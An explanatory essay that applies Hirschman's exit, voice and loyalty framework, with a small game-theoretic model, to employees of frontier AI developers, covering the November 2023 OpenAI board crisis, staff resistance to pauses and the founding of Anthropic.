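# Exit and voice among employees of frontier AI developers

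## What are exit, voice and loyalty?

An employee who believes that their company is taking unacceptable risks can resign, or can stay and try to change what the company does. The economist Albert O. Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, where he examined when each helps a failing organisation recover. He was thinking of customers, party members and citizens at least as much as staff, but his scheme fits a recurring problem at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the people who build those models think their employer is acting dangerously, and they have to decide whether they can do more about it from inside or outside.

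Exit here means leaving an organisation in response to its decline or misconduct. Somebody who leaves for a better salary has not exited in this sense, though both departures look the same in staff records. Voice means trying to change an organisation by objecting, whether in a private complaint or a public letter. Hirschman wrote that it "can be graduated, all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave than their alternatives alone would suggest.

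### How leaving and complaining alert managers

Hirschman began from the fact that organisations decline. A firm's product gets worse, or a school's teaching slips. Some members notice and either leave or complain. He expected that managers who received complaints would usually look for the cause and try to fix it, and that losing customers could also warn them.

Economists of Hirschman's day mostly trusted exit. In a market, buyers can leave one seller for another without explaining themselves, and the sellers who lose them must improve or shrink. Economists associated voice with politics and thought it slow and quarrelsome by comparison. Milton Friedman had argued that school vouchers would let parents express their views directly, by moving a child from one school to another, instead of having to use "cumbrous political channels." Hirschman quoted the passage as an example of how economists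 overlooked the value of voice.

But moving a child does not express much of a view. Peter Levine argues in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that exit confers no information, because a count of the leavers does not show why they left or what would have kept them. That is slightly too strong, since a sudden rise in departures does suggest that something is wrong, but managers need a complaint to find out what. Suppose five researchers leave a company's safety team in one quarter. They may have wanted more money, been exhausted, or thought that the company was about to release a model it could not control. An exit interview might reveal the reason, but an employee who explains their objection in one is already using voice. An employee who resigns publicly and states their objection gives the reason to everyone at once.

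Levine adds that managers may be glad to see people go, a point that matters more for employers than for shops. When families leave a city's public schools, the workload shrinks and the most troublesome parents often leave, while senior officials are the last to lose their jobs. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if the people who run it lose something they want to keep. For employees, the measure of this is staff leverage, meaning the harm that staff can do to an employer's plans by leaving or refusing to work. A critic whom the company can replace in a month has very little leverage, however good the criticism. An exit threat, meaning an open or implied statement that staff will leave unless something changes, is also weak if the company can quickly replace them.

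### The seesaw between exit and voice

Hirschman's best-known claim is that exit competes with voice, because the easier it is to leave, the less likely people are to complain. His example is a state school whose teaching gets worse while private schools take any child whose parents can pay. The parents who care most about quality, and for whom the fees matter relatively little, move their children. Parents with less to spend may notice the same decline but be unable to afford the fees. The school eventually loses enough pupils for its managers to know there is a problem. But the school doesn't improve, because the managers have no financial incentive to fix it and the parents who could have identified exactly where the teaching had failed have left.

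The damage to the school depends more on which families leave than on how many. A school that lost the same number of families at random would keep its share of demanding parents. The same reasoning applies to a company. If four people on a team of twenty regularly argue for safety in meetings, and those four resign, the team loses a fifth of its members and most of its advocacy for safety. Hirschman even suggested that a tight monopoly could be preferable for goods of this kind, because it would keep the demanding customers from leaving.

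Governments have used exit to weaken voice. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their political enemies to go into exile. He thought the region's generous right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A company that parts with its internal critics on friendly terms may also face less criticism from within, whether or not it intends to.

Voice also affects exit. Fewer members leave when they have a working channel for complaints, but if managers stifle dissent, leaving is the only way left to show discontent. For example, research on schoolteachers links the sense of voice they get from a union to lower turnover.

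The evidence for the claim is mixed, and most of it comes from settings very different from an AI company. Some research on workplace disputes supports Hirschman, finding that workers were more likely to speak up if they had few chances to leave and had found it hard to get in. But a test among users of public services found that the number of exit options had no effect on voice, and found no sign that loyalty altered the relation. A response from the provider did raise satisfaction and lower the intention to leave. Richard Simmons, reviewing a book by the political scientists Keith Dowding and Peter John, presents their five-year panel study of British citizens as the first thorough empirical study of these ideas, which suggests that the theory went without thorough testing for a long time. None of the people in these studies could leave and start a competing company, as a senior AI researcher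 can. It is therefore best to check whether the mechanism in the school story appears in the AI cases rather than assume that it does.

### How loyalty delays exit

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why people with good alternatives stay to complain, even when leaving is easy and complaining is slow. A parent attached to a school, for example, gives it another year and spends that year arguing with the head teacher. This delay helps the organisation because it keeps the most alert members around long enough for managers to hear from them. The delay does not always last, and loyal members try hardest when they expect to be heard and believe they can reform the organisation.

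Hirschman thought loyalty mattered especially in organisations that are hard to join. Jobs at frontier AI developers are hard to get, so his theory would predict a good deal of loyalty among their employees. But an employee who stays because valuable shares have not yet vested is responding to the money they would lose by leaving. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense is whatever keeps them there beyond that financial incentive, such as attachment to colleagues or belief in what the company set out to do. An outsider who sees only that someone stayed usually cannot tell why.

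### Why employees are not customers

Complaining is riskier for an employee than for a customer, who risks little beyond the time it takes. The people an employee complains to set their pay, assign their work and can dismiss them. Hirschman's original framework assumed that the complainer had some power over the seller, but in most workplaces the employer has authority over the complainer.

Hirschman's customer chooses between buying elsewhere, which is certain, and staying in the hope that the product will improve. For most employees, leaving is the less certain choice, because the next job may pay less or may not materialise. How risky it is depends on the employee's outside option, meaning the best alternative open to them if they leave. A researcher with two standing offers from competitors is in this respect closer to Hirschman's customer than to an ordinary worker, so one would expect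 the option of exit to discourage voice more strongly in that researcher's case.

Loyalty also has different effects at work. Hirschman expected loyal customers to complain rather than leave. But managers may see an employee who objects as disloyal or disruptive, and employees know this, so a loyal employee may keep quiet. Writers on employment therefore added a further response, silence, which means staying without objecting. Some call it neglect and others toleration. To an outsider, a worried employee who says nothing looks the same as a contented one, so a low rate of resignations is weak evidence that the staff approve.

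People can voice discontent in many ways short of open protest. Members of China's new middle class, most of whom work for the state and owe their position to it, tend to blame lower-level officials for carrying out a policy badly rather than criticize the policy itself. Employees can similarly complain that a test was rushed when they really object to the decision to release the product. Middle managers feel a particular strain because they have to enforce changes and are also supposed to pass concerns about them upwards.

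Contracts can make speaking out even riskier. A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, so even someone who has quit may not be able to safely explain why.

### What the critics found missing

Keith Dowding (2015), in *Albert O. Hirschman, Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, summarises several criticisms of Hirschman's book. One is that exit and voice are not strictly alternatives, because people can use them together. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* gives the example of a parent who takes her child out of the public school but still attends school board meetings and gives a little money to the parents' association. Similarly, emigrants often keep close ties to their country of origin and continue to claim a say in its affairs.

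Hirschman later qualified his claim that exit reduces voice. Looking back on the book and the responses to it, he argued that voice can complement exit and sometimes supersede it, and in 1993 he acknowledged that departures from East Germany had set off protest there instead of reducing it. This makes the claim a much weaker rule about resignations. Whether a critic's departure leads to more or less dissent within a company depends on what the critic says afterwards and how the remaining colleagues react.

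Critics also complain that Hirschman paid too little attention to collective action problems. These arise when everyone in a group would gain if enough of them acted, but each would prefer that somebody else took the risk. Suppose two hundred employees all think a release should wait. An open letter signed by all of them might delay it, but the first ten to sign take most of the risk, and everyone who agrees with them gets the delay whether or not they signed. It is quite possible that nobody will sign first, even if most of the staff agree.

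*The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John) addresses this by splitting voice into private complaint, voting and collective action. One person can complain privately, but collective action needs many people, and the difficulty of organising them is a separate obstacle from any fear of the boss. Employees usually can't vote on a company's decisions, so voting is mostly irrelevant to them. *Spanning Exit and Voice* (John and Dowding 2016) describes trade-offs over collective action as one of the main things the framework helps political scientists understand, so the framework seems able to fill the gap in the original account.

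Dowding also reports the criticism that loyalty can lead to silence as well as voice, which agrees with what employment researchers found. Strong loyalty at a company could therefore mean that people with doubts are staying to argue or that they are keeping quiet, and Hirschman's scheme does not by itself predict which.

Difficulties of this sort may explain why the theory, though admired, has been hard to test. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty: Analytic and Empirical Developments*, Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed the research that the book had inspired and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They argued that the theory is more complex than it looks, and that researchers need to distinguish different aspects of exit and of voice before they can test it.

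### Rivals, and a project that has none

For AI companies, the most important difference between kinds of exit is probably where the employee goes. In the school example there is always another school, and in a market there is nearly always another seller. Hirschman's customers hurt a declining firm by taking their money to a different seller. Employees who resign may join a competitor, found one, or leave the industry. The old employer loses their work in each case, but a competitor gains it only if they join or found one.

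This would matter a great deal if one developer pulled far enough ahead. A dominant project is an AI project so far ahead that no rival can match it or usefully employ the people who leave it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all opposition, including governments. A project could be dominant without having a decisive strategic advantage if, for example, it were years ahead of every other developer but still had to obey court orders.

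Resignations may restrain an AI company mainly because it fears strengthening a competitor, or mainly because it loses the work those employees did. If the fear of strengthening a competitor matters more, staff will lose influence over a developer as it pulls ahead, and may have almost none by the time its decisions matter most. If the lost work matters more, resignations could still restrain a dominant project for as long as it needed people to do that work.

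## When does a threat to leave change what an employer does?

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned Hirschman's scheme into a game-theoretic model of a citizen and a government, because they thought the lack of a formal version had muddled research on the scheme. The same model fits a group of staff and their employer. It shows how losing the staff's work, and losing it to a competitor, each affect whether the employer gives in when staff threaten to leave.

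### Staff and employer as players

Before the game starts, the employer has taken something from its staff that both sides value at 1. Suppose a company promised its researchers a month of safety testing before a release, then cancelled the testing to start selling sooner. The staff move first. They can leave and get E, the value of their outside option relative to staying on the new terms. They can stay, say nothing and get 0. Or they can object, losing c in time, goodwill and perhaps career prospects. The employer then either restores the testing or ignores them. If it ignores them, they choose again between leaving and staying. The employer values their staying at L, on top of the value of whatever it took.

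| Outcome | Staff receive | Employer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave at once | E | 1 |
| Staff stay silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Staff object, employer gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Staff object, employer ignores them, they leave | E − c | 1 |
| Staff object, employer ignores them, they stay | −c | 1 + L |

Clark and colleagues call the second outcome "loyalty", by which they mean only that people stay and accept the change. For employees, this means staying silent. Someone who stays but stops making an effort counts in their account as having left.

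We can solve this game by working backwards from the last decision. Staff whom the employer has ignored have lost c whether they leave or stay, so they leave if E > 0 and stay otherwise. The employer can predict this. If they would stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring them and L by giving way, so it ignores them. If they would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring them and L by giving way, so it gives way when L > 1. A threat to leave therefore works only if the staff have somewhere better to go (E > 0) and the employer values keeping them more than what it took (L > 1).

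A good outside offer gives an employee no leverage over a company that can do without them. In Clark and colleagues' game, complaining works because the employer believes the employee would otherwise leave. This reverses the reasoning of Hirschman, who thought people would often decide whether to leave by asking whether complaining was likely to work.

Whether staff object also depends on c. Winning is worth 1 − c to them, so anyone whose E is higher than that leaves immediately, even if the employer would have given way. Hirschman's better-off parents, who might have forced the school to improve but moved their children instead, may have been in this position. Better exit options therefore reduce voice over only part of the range. If an employer depends on its staff and c is 0.2, silent staff start to object as E rises past 0, and objectors start leaving without objecting only when E passes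 0.8.

### When a rival gains from the leavers

In the published game, an employer whose staff leave still gets the full payoff of 1, wherever they go. This reference's own extension adds R, the harm done to the employer when leavers strengthen a rival. R lowers the employer's payoff from 1 to 1 − R in the two outcomes where staff leave, and changes nothing else. An employer whose staff will leave if ignored now compares L with 1 − R, so it gives way only if L + R > 1 and, as before, E > 0.

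Suppose, for illustration, that E = 0.3, c = 0.2, L = 0.7 and R = 0.6. Staff whose objection is ignored will leave, because leaving gives them 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and staying gives them −0.2. The employer gets 0.4 if they leave and 0.7 if it gives way, so it gives way. Staff therefore get 0.8 from objecting, compared with 0.3 from leaving at once and 0 from staying silent, so they object and win. If there were no rival to join, the employer would ignore them, because it would get 1 from doing so and only 0.7 from giving way.

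Employees differ a great deal in how much valuable knowledge they would take to a competitor. Someone who knows how the company trained its newest model would take more than someone who drafts its policy papers, and the company may know this when either of them complains.

Clark and colleagues then add an opening move in which the government, here the employer, decides whether to take the benefit at all. An employer that expects to have to give in to an objection does better not to take it, since it ends up with L either way and avoids a dispute. Staff with the most leverage would then rarely need to use it, and a count of protests and resignations would miss them. Open disputes are also a biased sample, because in the game they happen only when one side has misjudged the other.

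### Persuasion, doubt and acting together

The model's biggest omission is persuasion. Hirschman's managers could learn something from a complaint. Clark and colleagues assume that the government acted deliberately and knows what it took, so it learns nothing from an objection, which works only as a threat. But a researcher may show her manager that a safety test had a bug, and the manager may agree to run it again, whether or not she has anywhere else to go. The two conditions describe when staff can force an employer to do something, but staff can still persuade it when those conditions aren't met.

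Both players in the basic game also know all the numbers, so staff object only when it will work. When Clark and colleagues drop this assumption, they find that doubt tends to help the weaker side. If an employer can't tell staff who would leave from staff who are bluffing, both kinds object, and it gives way if it thinks the threat is likely enough to be real. If p is the employer's estimate of the chance that ignored staff will leave, then with R included, ignoring them brings 1 − R with probability p and 1 + L otherwise, an average of 1 + L − p(L + R). Giving way brings L, so the employer gives way when p > 1/(L + R), which is about 0.77 with the numbers above. If its estimate were two in three, it would ignore them. Doubt can also hurt, since people who are unsure whether the company needs them may leave without trying an objection that would have worked.

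The game also treats the staff as a single player. Clark and colleagues chose this because they want to study power in groups that have already solved their collective action problem, which they say may be necessary but is far from enough. This assumption leaves out a lot for a company of several hundred people. Losing one engineer is a nuisance, but the company may not survive losing seven hundred. Staying is also worth less to each employee once the others have gone, so the payoff of 0 for silence depends on what employees expect each other to do. In Gehlbach's earlier formal model of exit and voice, members must spend resources to gain a say and leaders may suppress it, which is closer to life in a company. Still, a game with one player on each side can't represent the possibility that people with poor alternatives organise better than people with good ones, because they have no other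 remedy and have known each other for longer.

### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI staff made the largest public exit threat any AI developer has faced. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the company, including its commercial arm. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as a director. Brockman then resigned from the company. The four directors responsible were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

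Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. McCauley later testified in a deposition that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On Sunday, staff learned that Altman was not coming back, and the board released a statement standing by its decision and blaming his "lack of transparency" (The Verge, 2026).

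On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research unit at Microsoft and that other OpenAI employees would be welcome to join them. Black Enterprise reported that OpenAI's board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. A letter to the board began circulating the same day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes passages in which the staff first write that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the whole board resigns, appoints two new lead independent directors and reinstates Altman and Brockman. They add that Microsoft has assured them there are jobs for everyone.

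The number of signatures grew through the day. The Associated Press reported that a majority of the 770 employees appeared to have signed, but it could not confirm that every name was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). By the end of Monday, 747 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. Talks resumed on Tuesday, and Altman was reinstated less than five days after his dismissal (Fortune, 2023). Toner and McCauley left the board but D'Angelo kept his seat, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for.

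Before Microsoft's offer on Monday, an employee who walked out had to find a new job alone and would probably lose their colleagues. After it, leaving meant a job with the same colleagues under the same chief executive, even for people whom competitors would not normally have bid for. Clark and colleagues describe a similar change in East Germany, where most people had seemed to accept the regime until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989 and gave them a way out. Protests followed. The offer also made it easier to act together, because a guaranteed job removed much of the risk of signing early. Each new signature then made it more likely that anyone who stayed would be working in an empty office.

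The board's potential loss is harder to estimate because the board did not exist to make money. Sutskever described one exchange in sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in Sutskever's paraphrase, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In terms of the game, her reply meant that L was small, because a threat to destroy a company has little effect on a director who thinks the world might be better off without it.

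Microsoft's offer made that position much harder to hold. The staff would have continued the same work inside a company where OpenAI's directors had no say. A director who could accept OpenAI's collapse might still have been unwilling to lose its whole staff to Microsoft, and that loss belongs in R. This is an inference from the timing, because the directors' reasons are poorly documented. A lawyer asked Sutskever under oath why the board had agreed to resign and bring Altman back, but the published transcript contains no answer. Sutskever's reasons seem to have had more to do with L. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying at the 2026 trial that he "didn't want it to be destroyed", referring to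 the company.

Investors also wanted Altman back. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder, according to The Guardian, and supplied much of its computing power. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, because the board resisted investors all weekend and reversed its decision the day after almost everyone had signed. But Microsoft's job offer came on the same day as the letter, and without the offer the letter would have been a much weaker threat. The reversal was probably the work of the staff and Microsoft together.

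### Why did almost everyone sign?

Much of the later evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Witnesses were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and many had money or a reputation at stake.

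Devotion to Altman is the obvious reason for staff to have signed the letter, but at least one signatory gave a different reason. Many staff posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and the letter demanded Altman's return by name. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later left when the company dissolved her team, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She was a witness for Musk, whose lawyers had no wish to show that safety staff admired Altman, so her account needs some caution. But she gave it under oath, and it matches what the executives were telling the board at the time.

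According to her testimony, Campbell signed the threat to join Microsoft because she wanted to avoid moving there. If her E was below 0, she was bluffing, and an employer can't tell bluffers from employees who would leave. Nobody knows how many others were in her position. The directors had to judge whether enough of the 747 would go, and they could find out only by refusing the letter's demands.

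Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Press reports at the time described a pending sale of staff shares to outside investors that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put it in doubt. Employees who hoped to sell had a strong reason to want the old management back. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and WIRED reported that Sutskever's was worth about $7 billion. Both figures date from 2026, when the company was worth around ten times as much, so they overstate what people stood to lose in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, but this is weak evidence because few witnesses would admit to such a worry.

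Financial interest explains why OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return better than it explains why they threatened to leave. A mass move to Microsoft would have destroyed much of the value of their OpenAI shares, so someone who cared only about the share sale would have wanted Altman back and hoped that nobody had to carry out the threat. But an employee who expected everyone else to go had little to lose by joining them, because the shares would be worth very little even if that employee stayed.

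There was some pressure to sign as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at the company, agreed that the board should resign but did not sign because he objected to details of the letter. He has said that colleagues were pressed to add their names. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses his account in *OpenAI #8*, thinks it telling that so many of the people who refused were gone six months later. His most charitable reading is that people who disagreed with the company's direction felt unwelcome or thought their work was doing harm, and chose to leave. Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, and some of them may just have been on holiday, so their later departures are weak evidence of retaliation. Pressure of this kind also needs a majority to exert it, so it is unlikely to explain the first two hundred signatures, though it might explain the last two hundred.

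The board made all this easier by refusing to explain itself. In the full letter, which DailyAI published, the staff complain first about the process. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes their next complaint, that the directors have "never provided any written evidence". Written evidence did exist. Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", with screenshots that came mostly from Murati. He used a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He signed the staff letter a few days after sending the memo.

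It is unclear whether publishing the memo would have saved the board. Some of it was second-hand. One item concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through OpenAI's safety review, and Sutskever conceded in 2025 that he had not really known. But staff could at least have debated a detailed accusation. Instead, they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not give their reasons.

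The fact that 97% of 770 employees signed suggests that several of these motives were at work. Devotion to Altman and the size of shareholdings would probably vary a lot among them, since many were recent hires, so it would be surprising if either had moved nearly all of them. Fear that most of their colleagues were about to leave could have affected nearly everyone, whatever they thought of Altman. The most likely explanation is that people with strong personal or financial reasons signed early, and the rest followed because staying no longer seemed like a real option. Comparing the order in which people signed with the shares each person held would be a good test of this.

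### A threat that defeated the board

The staff won a dispute with the board, the one body that had the power to restrain the company. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018 she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its structure did not protect the directors from pressure from staff. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School paid by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He was assuming facts the lawyers had yet to prove, but OpenAI's directors did have the right to dismiss their chief executive. They did so on a Friday, and the dismissal had been undone by the middle of the following week.

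Clark and colleagues warn against assuming that a government does good when it gives way to its citizens. The benefit it had taken from them may have been an unfair advantage over others, and people often praise officials for ignoring special interests. The same caution applies when an employer gives way to its staff, because the conditions E > 0 and L + R > 1 are equally easy to meet whether the staff want more testing or less.

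The senior executives, like the employees, wanted Altman back and told the board so. McCauley heard reports that Altman himself was phoning employees. If staff will leave with a chief executive, he can use their threat as his own, which makes him hard for any board to remove. Another effect, according to Campbell, was that the new directors after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

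OpenAI would not necessarily have been safer if the dismissal had held. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*, Toner testified that the directors acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour rather than any one act. They were not trying to stop a particular release. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, yet he called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. If the directors had refused to back down and most of the staff had left, those employees would have been building the same systems at Microsoft, the outcome Campbell signed to prevent.

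Microsoft was offering to hire the whole OpenAI team, and any other kind of exit would have had some disadvantage for the staff who left. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance, told Fortune (2023) that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow its innovation if the value lay in having everyone in one place. If the staff had scattered among five employers, they would have hurt OpenAI badly but done much less for any one competitor.

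### Would staff let a company pause?

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay that cites the OpenAI revolt, argues that if staff can reverse the dismissal of a chief executive, they might also be able to reverse a decision to stop work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay is about conditional pauses, in which a company commits to halting the development of more capable models if they become too dangerous. It says it would not be surprising if an overnight pause set off a backlash about as large as the one in 2023.

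The employees hit hardest by a pause would be those who make the models more capable. They tend to have high status and long service, so colleagues listen to them, and they know things that would speed up a competitor that had not paused. A company that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway may lose them to companies that carry on. According to the essay, their leaving would also harm everyone else by bringing a second or third company closer to the level of capability that had frightened the first.

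In the game, suppose a pause is worth 1 to the company's leaders, and L is 0.7 and R is 0.6 for its capabilities researchers. If those researchers would leave rather than sit idle, the leaders would have to resume training. Leaders who foresaw this would not pause at all, and no dispute would reach the newspapers. They would still pause if they valued it at more than 1.3, so the threat makes a pause harder to justify without ruling one out. The threat also affects cautious leaders more than reckless ones. Leaders who care only about their own company count only the harm that leavers do to it, while those who worry about AI in general also count the danger of a faster competitor, so their R is higher.

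Most of the essay's remedies make staying more attractive. Companies could give staff early warning, plan new roles for them, or offer paid leave, if necessary for years. A reader replied that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if capabilities work stops, since a pause would cut the value of their shares. That seems right, and the 2023 share sale shows why it matters. An agreement between companies to pause together would do more than any of these remedies because it would lower both E and R, but no company can arrange one alone.

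Other readers thought the problem was less serious or lay elsewhere. One pointed out that software companies reorganise all the time, that people who keep servers running or clean data barely notice what the servers and data are for, and that fairly few researchers would have to change what they do. Another thought that a company already devoting a large share of its effort to safety could absorb everyone else into that work, while a company with a token safety team could not, and would be unlikely to pause anyway. A more pessimistic reader argued that skilled people are scarce only because so few have ever had access to large computing clusters, so paying them to stay idle would hold a competitor back only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the same skills. If so, R falls over time, and so does the leverage of the people who might resist a pause.

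The essay's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how these companies govern themselves, and the comparison with November 2023 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board gave no proper reasons for its decision, was opposed by the company's executives, and faced a rich outside company that had promised jobs to the entire staff. A chief executive who ordered a pause could publish the test results behind it and would not be organising employees to resist it. Some of those employees joined because they worried about the technology, and might welcome the pause. Staff might still resist, because in 2023 even a safety researcher signed the employees' letter, thinking the alternative was worse. During a pause, staff could easily reach the same conclusion about a competitor that was still training.

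Employees who want a pause can also threaten to leave, but they usually have less leverage. A safety researcher's departure may seriously weaken the company's judgement without making it lose a product or giving a competitor much it can use right away. If L is 0.3 and R is 0.2 for her team, the company can ignore a threat from the whole team.

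## What did Anthropic's founders achieve by leaving OpenAI?

Staff whose employer can safely ignore them can still leave and start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, which has since become one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

### Arguments inside OpenAI

Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote the fullest account of the years before the split, after interviewing current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished their article in 2026.

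Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and was thinking about quitting by the end of 2017. Greg Brockman had suggested raising money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason.

In early 2018 Elon Musk left OpenAI and Sam Altman took over. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with Altman's promise to him. The game in the previous section assumes that an employer who gives way keeps its word, but Amodei had only a promise.

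The siblings won a later dispute over the language models that became the GPT series. Brockman wanted to work on the models, but Dario wanted to keep him off the project entirely. Daniela, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join, and Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. In 2019 Altman made Dario vice president of research and told the board that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". At a meeting a few months later, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

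Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. He and nearly a dozen others left soon afterwards. They included Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work; and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper.

These quarrels were at least as much about people and power as about safety, and Hagey and Jin count power and credit among the reasons for the split. But power and safety are hard to separate. Amodei's last demand, to report to the board, may have been about both, since anyone who does so can take a safety objection past the chief executive.

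### What each side said afterwards

Readers could not have guessed any of this from the announcement that OpenAI (2020) published on 29 December. Altman wished the departing employees well and looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei had told colleagues that he was proud of their work together. OpenAI added that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Because the founders had left without objecting publicly, outsiders learned very little from their exit.

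The founders' explanation for leaving has become harsher over time. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said that seven people had moved together to make a "focused research bet" on building AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. Dario said they had been making the same bet inside OpenAI, but wanted an organisation that made every strategic decision with it in mind. By 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders had not seemed to take the dangers seriously. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that disagreements over safety were "not sufficient to leave" and that dishonesty made it hard to stay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he gave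 a similar reason, that although he had led the GPT-3 project, OpenAI's top leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

Anthropic now has a commercial reason to tell the story this way, since it presents itself as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. On the other hand, people are often polite about an employer when they leave. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, Sutskever, whom Amodei had not wanted in charge, also accused Altman of lying. Distrust was probably one reason for leaving in 2020, but there is too little evidence from that year to show how much it mattered.

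Brockman came to see a 2016 exchange with Dario Amodei as the core difference in philosophy between the two companies. Brockman had argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. In a written review in 2020, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report that attributed the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

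### Why founding a rival differs from resigning

When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost a group that had built GPT-3 together, which is a larger loss than one researcher resigning to teach at a university. The founders also created a company that could use what the group knew, and gave OpenAI's remaining employees another possible employer.

Amodei's departure failed as an exit threat because OpenAI did not meet his conditions. OpenAI seems to have expected little harm from a small research project that it hoped to collaborate with, so R looked low. But once Anthropic existed, anyone who threatened to leave had a better outside option and could do OpenAI more harm. In the previous section's last example, the employer could ignore a safety team with L = 0.3 and R = 0.2. If a competitor wants to hire the whole team and can use its work, R rises to 0.8 and L + R to 1.1, so the employer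 does better to give way.

Amodei thinks leaving has its main effect by setting an example. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he argued that trying to change a boss's vision by arguing is very unproductive, and that people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and run a "clean experiment". If the new company does well, he argued, customers, the public and job applicants will notice, and competitors will copy it. He calls this a race to the top, and says it does not matter who wins as long as everyone copies the good practices. The experiment isn't clean in the scientific sense, because the companies hire each other's staff and react to each other's releases, but the theory does predict that other companies will adopt Anthropic's safety practices.

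### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind copy Anthropic's framework?

The best test of what the founders achieved by leaving is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. It sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model must have when it reaches each one. A model at the third level could enable an unskilled person to take steps towards a biological weapon that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since done so.

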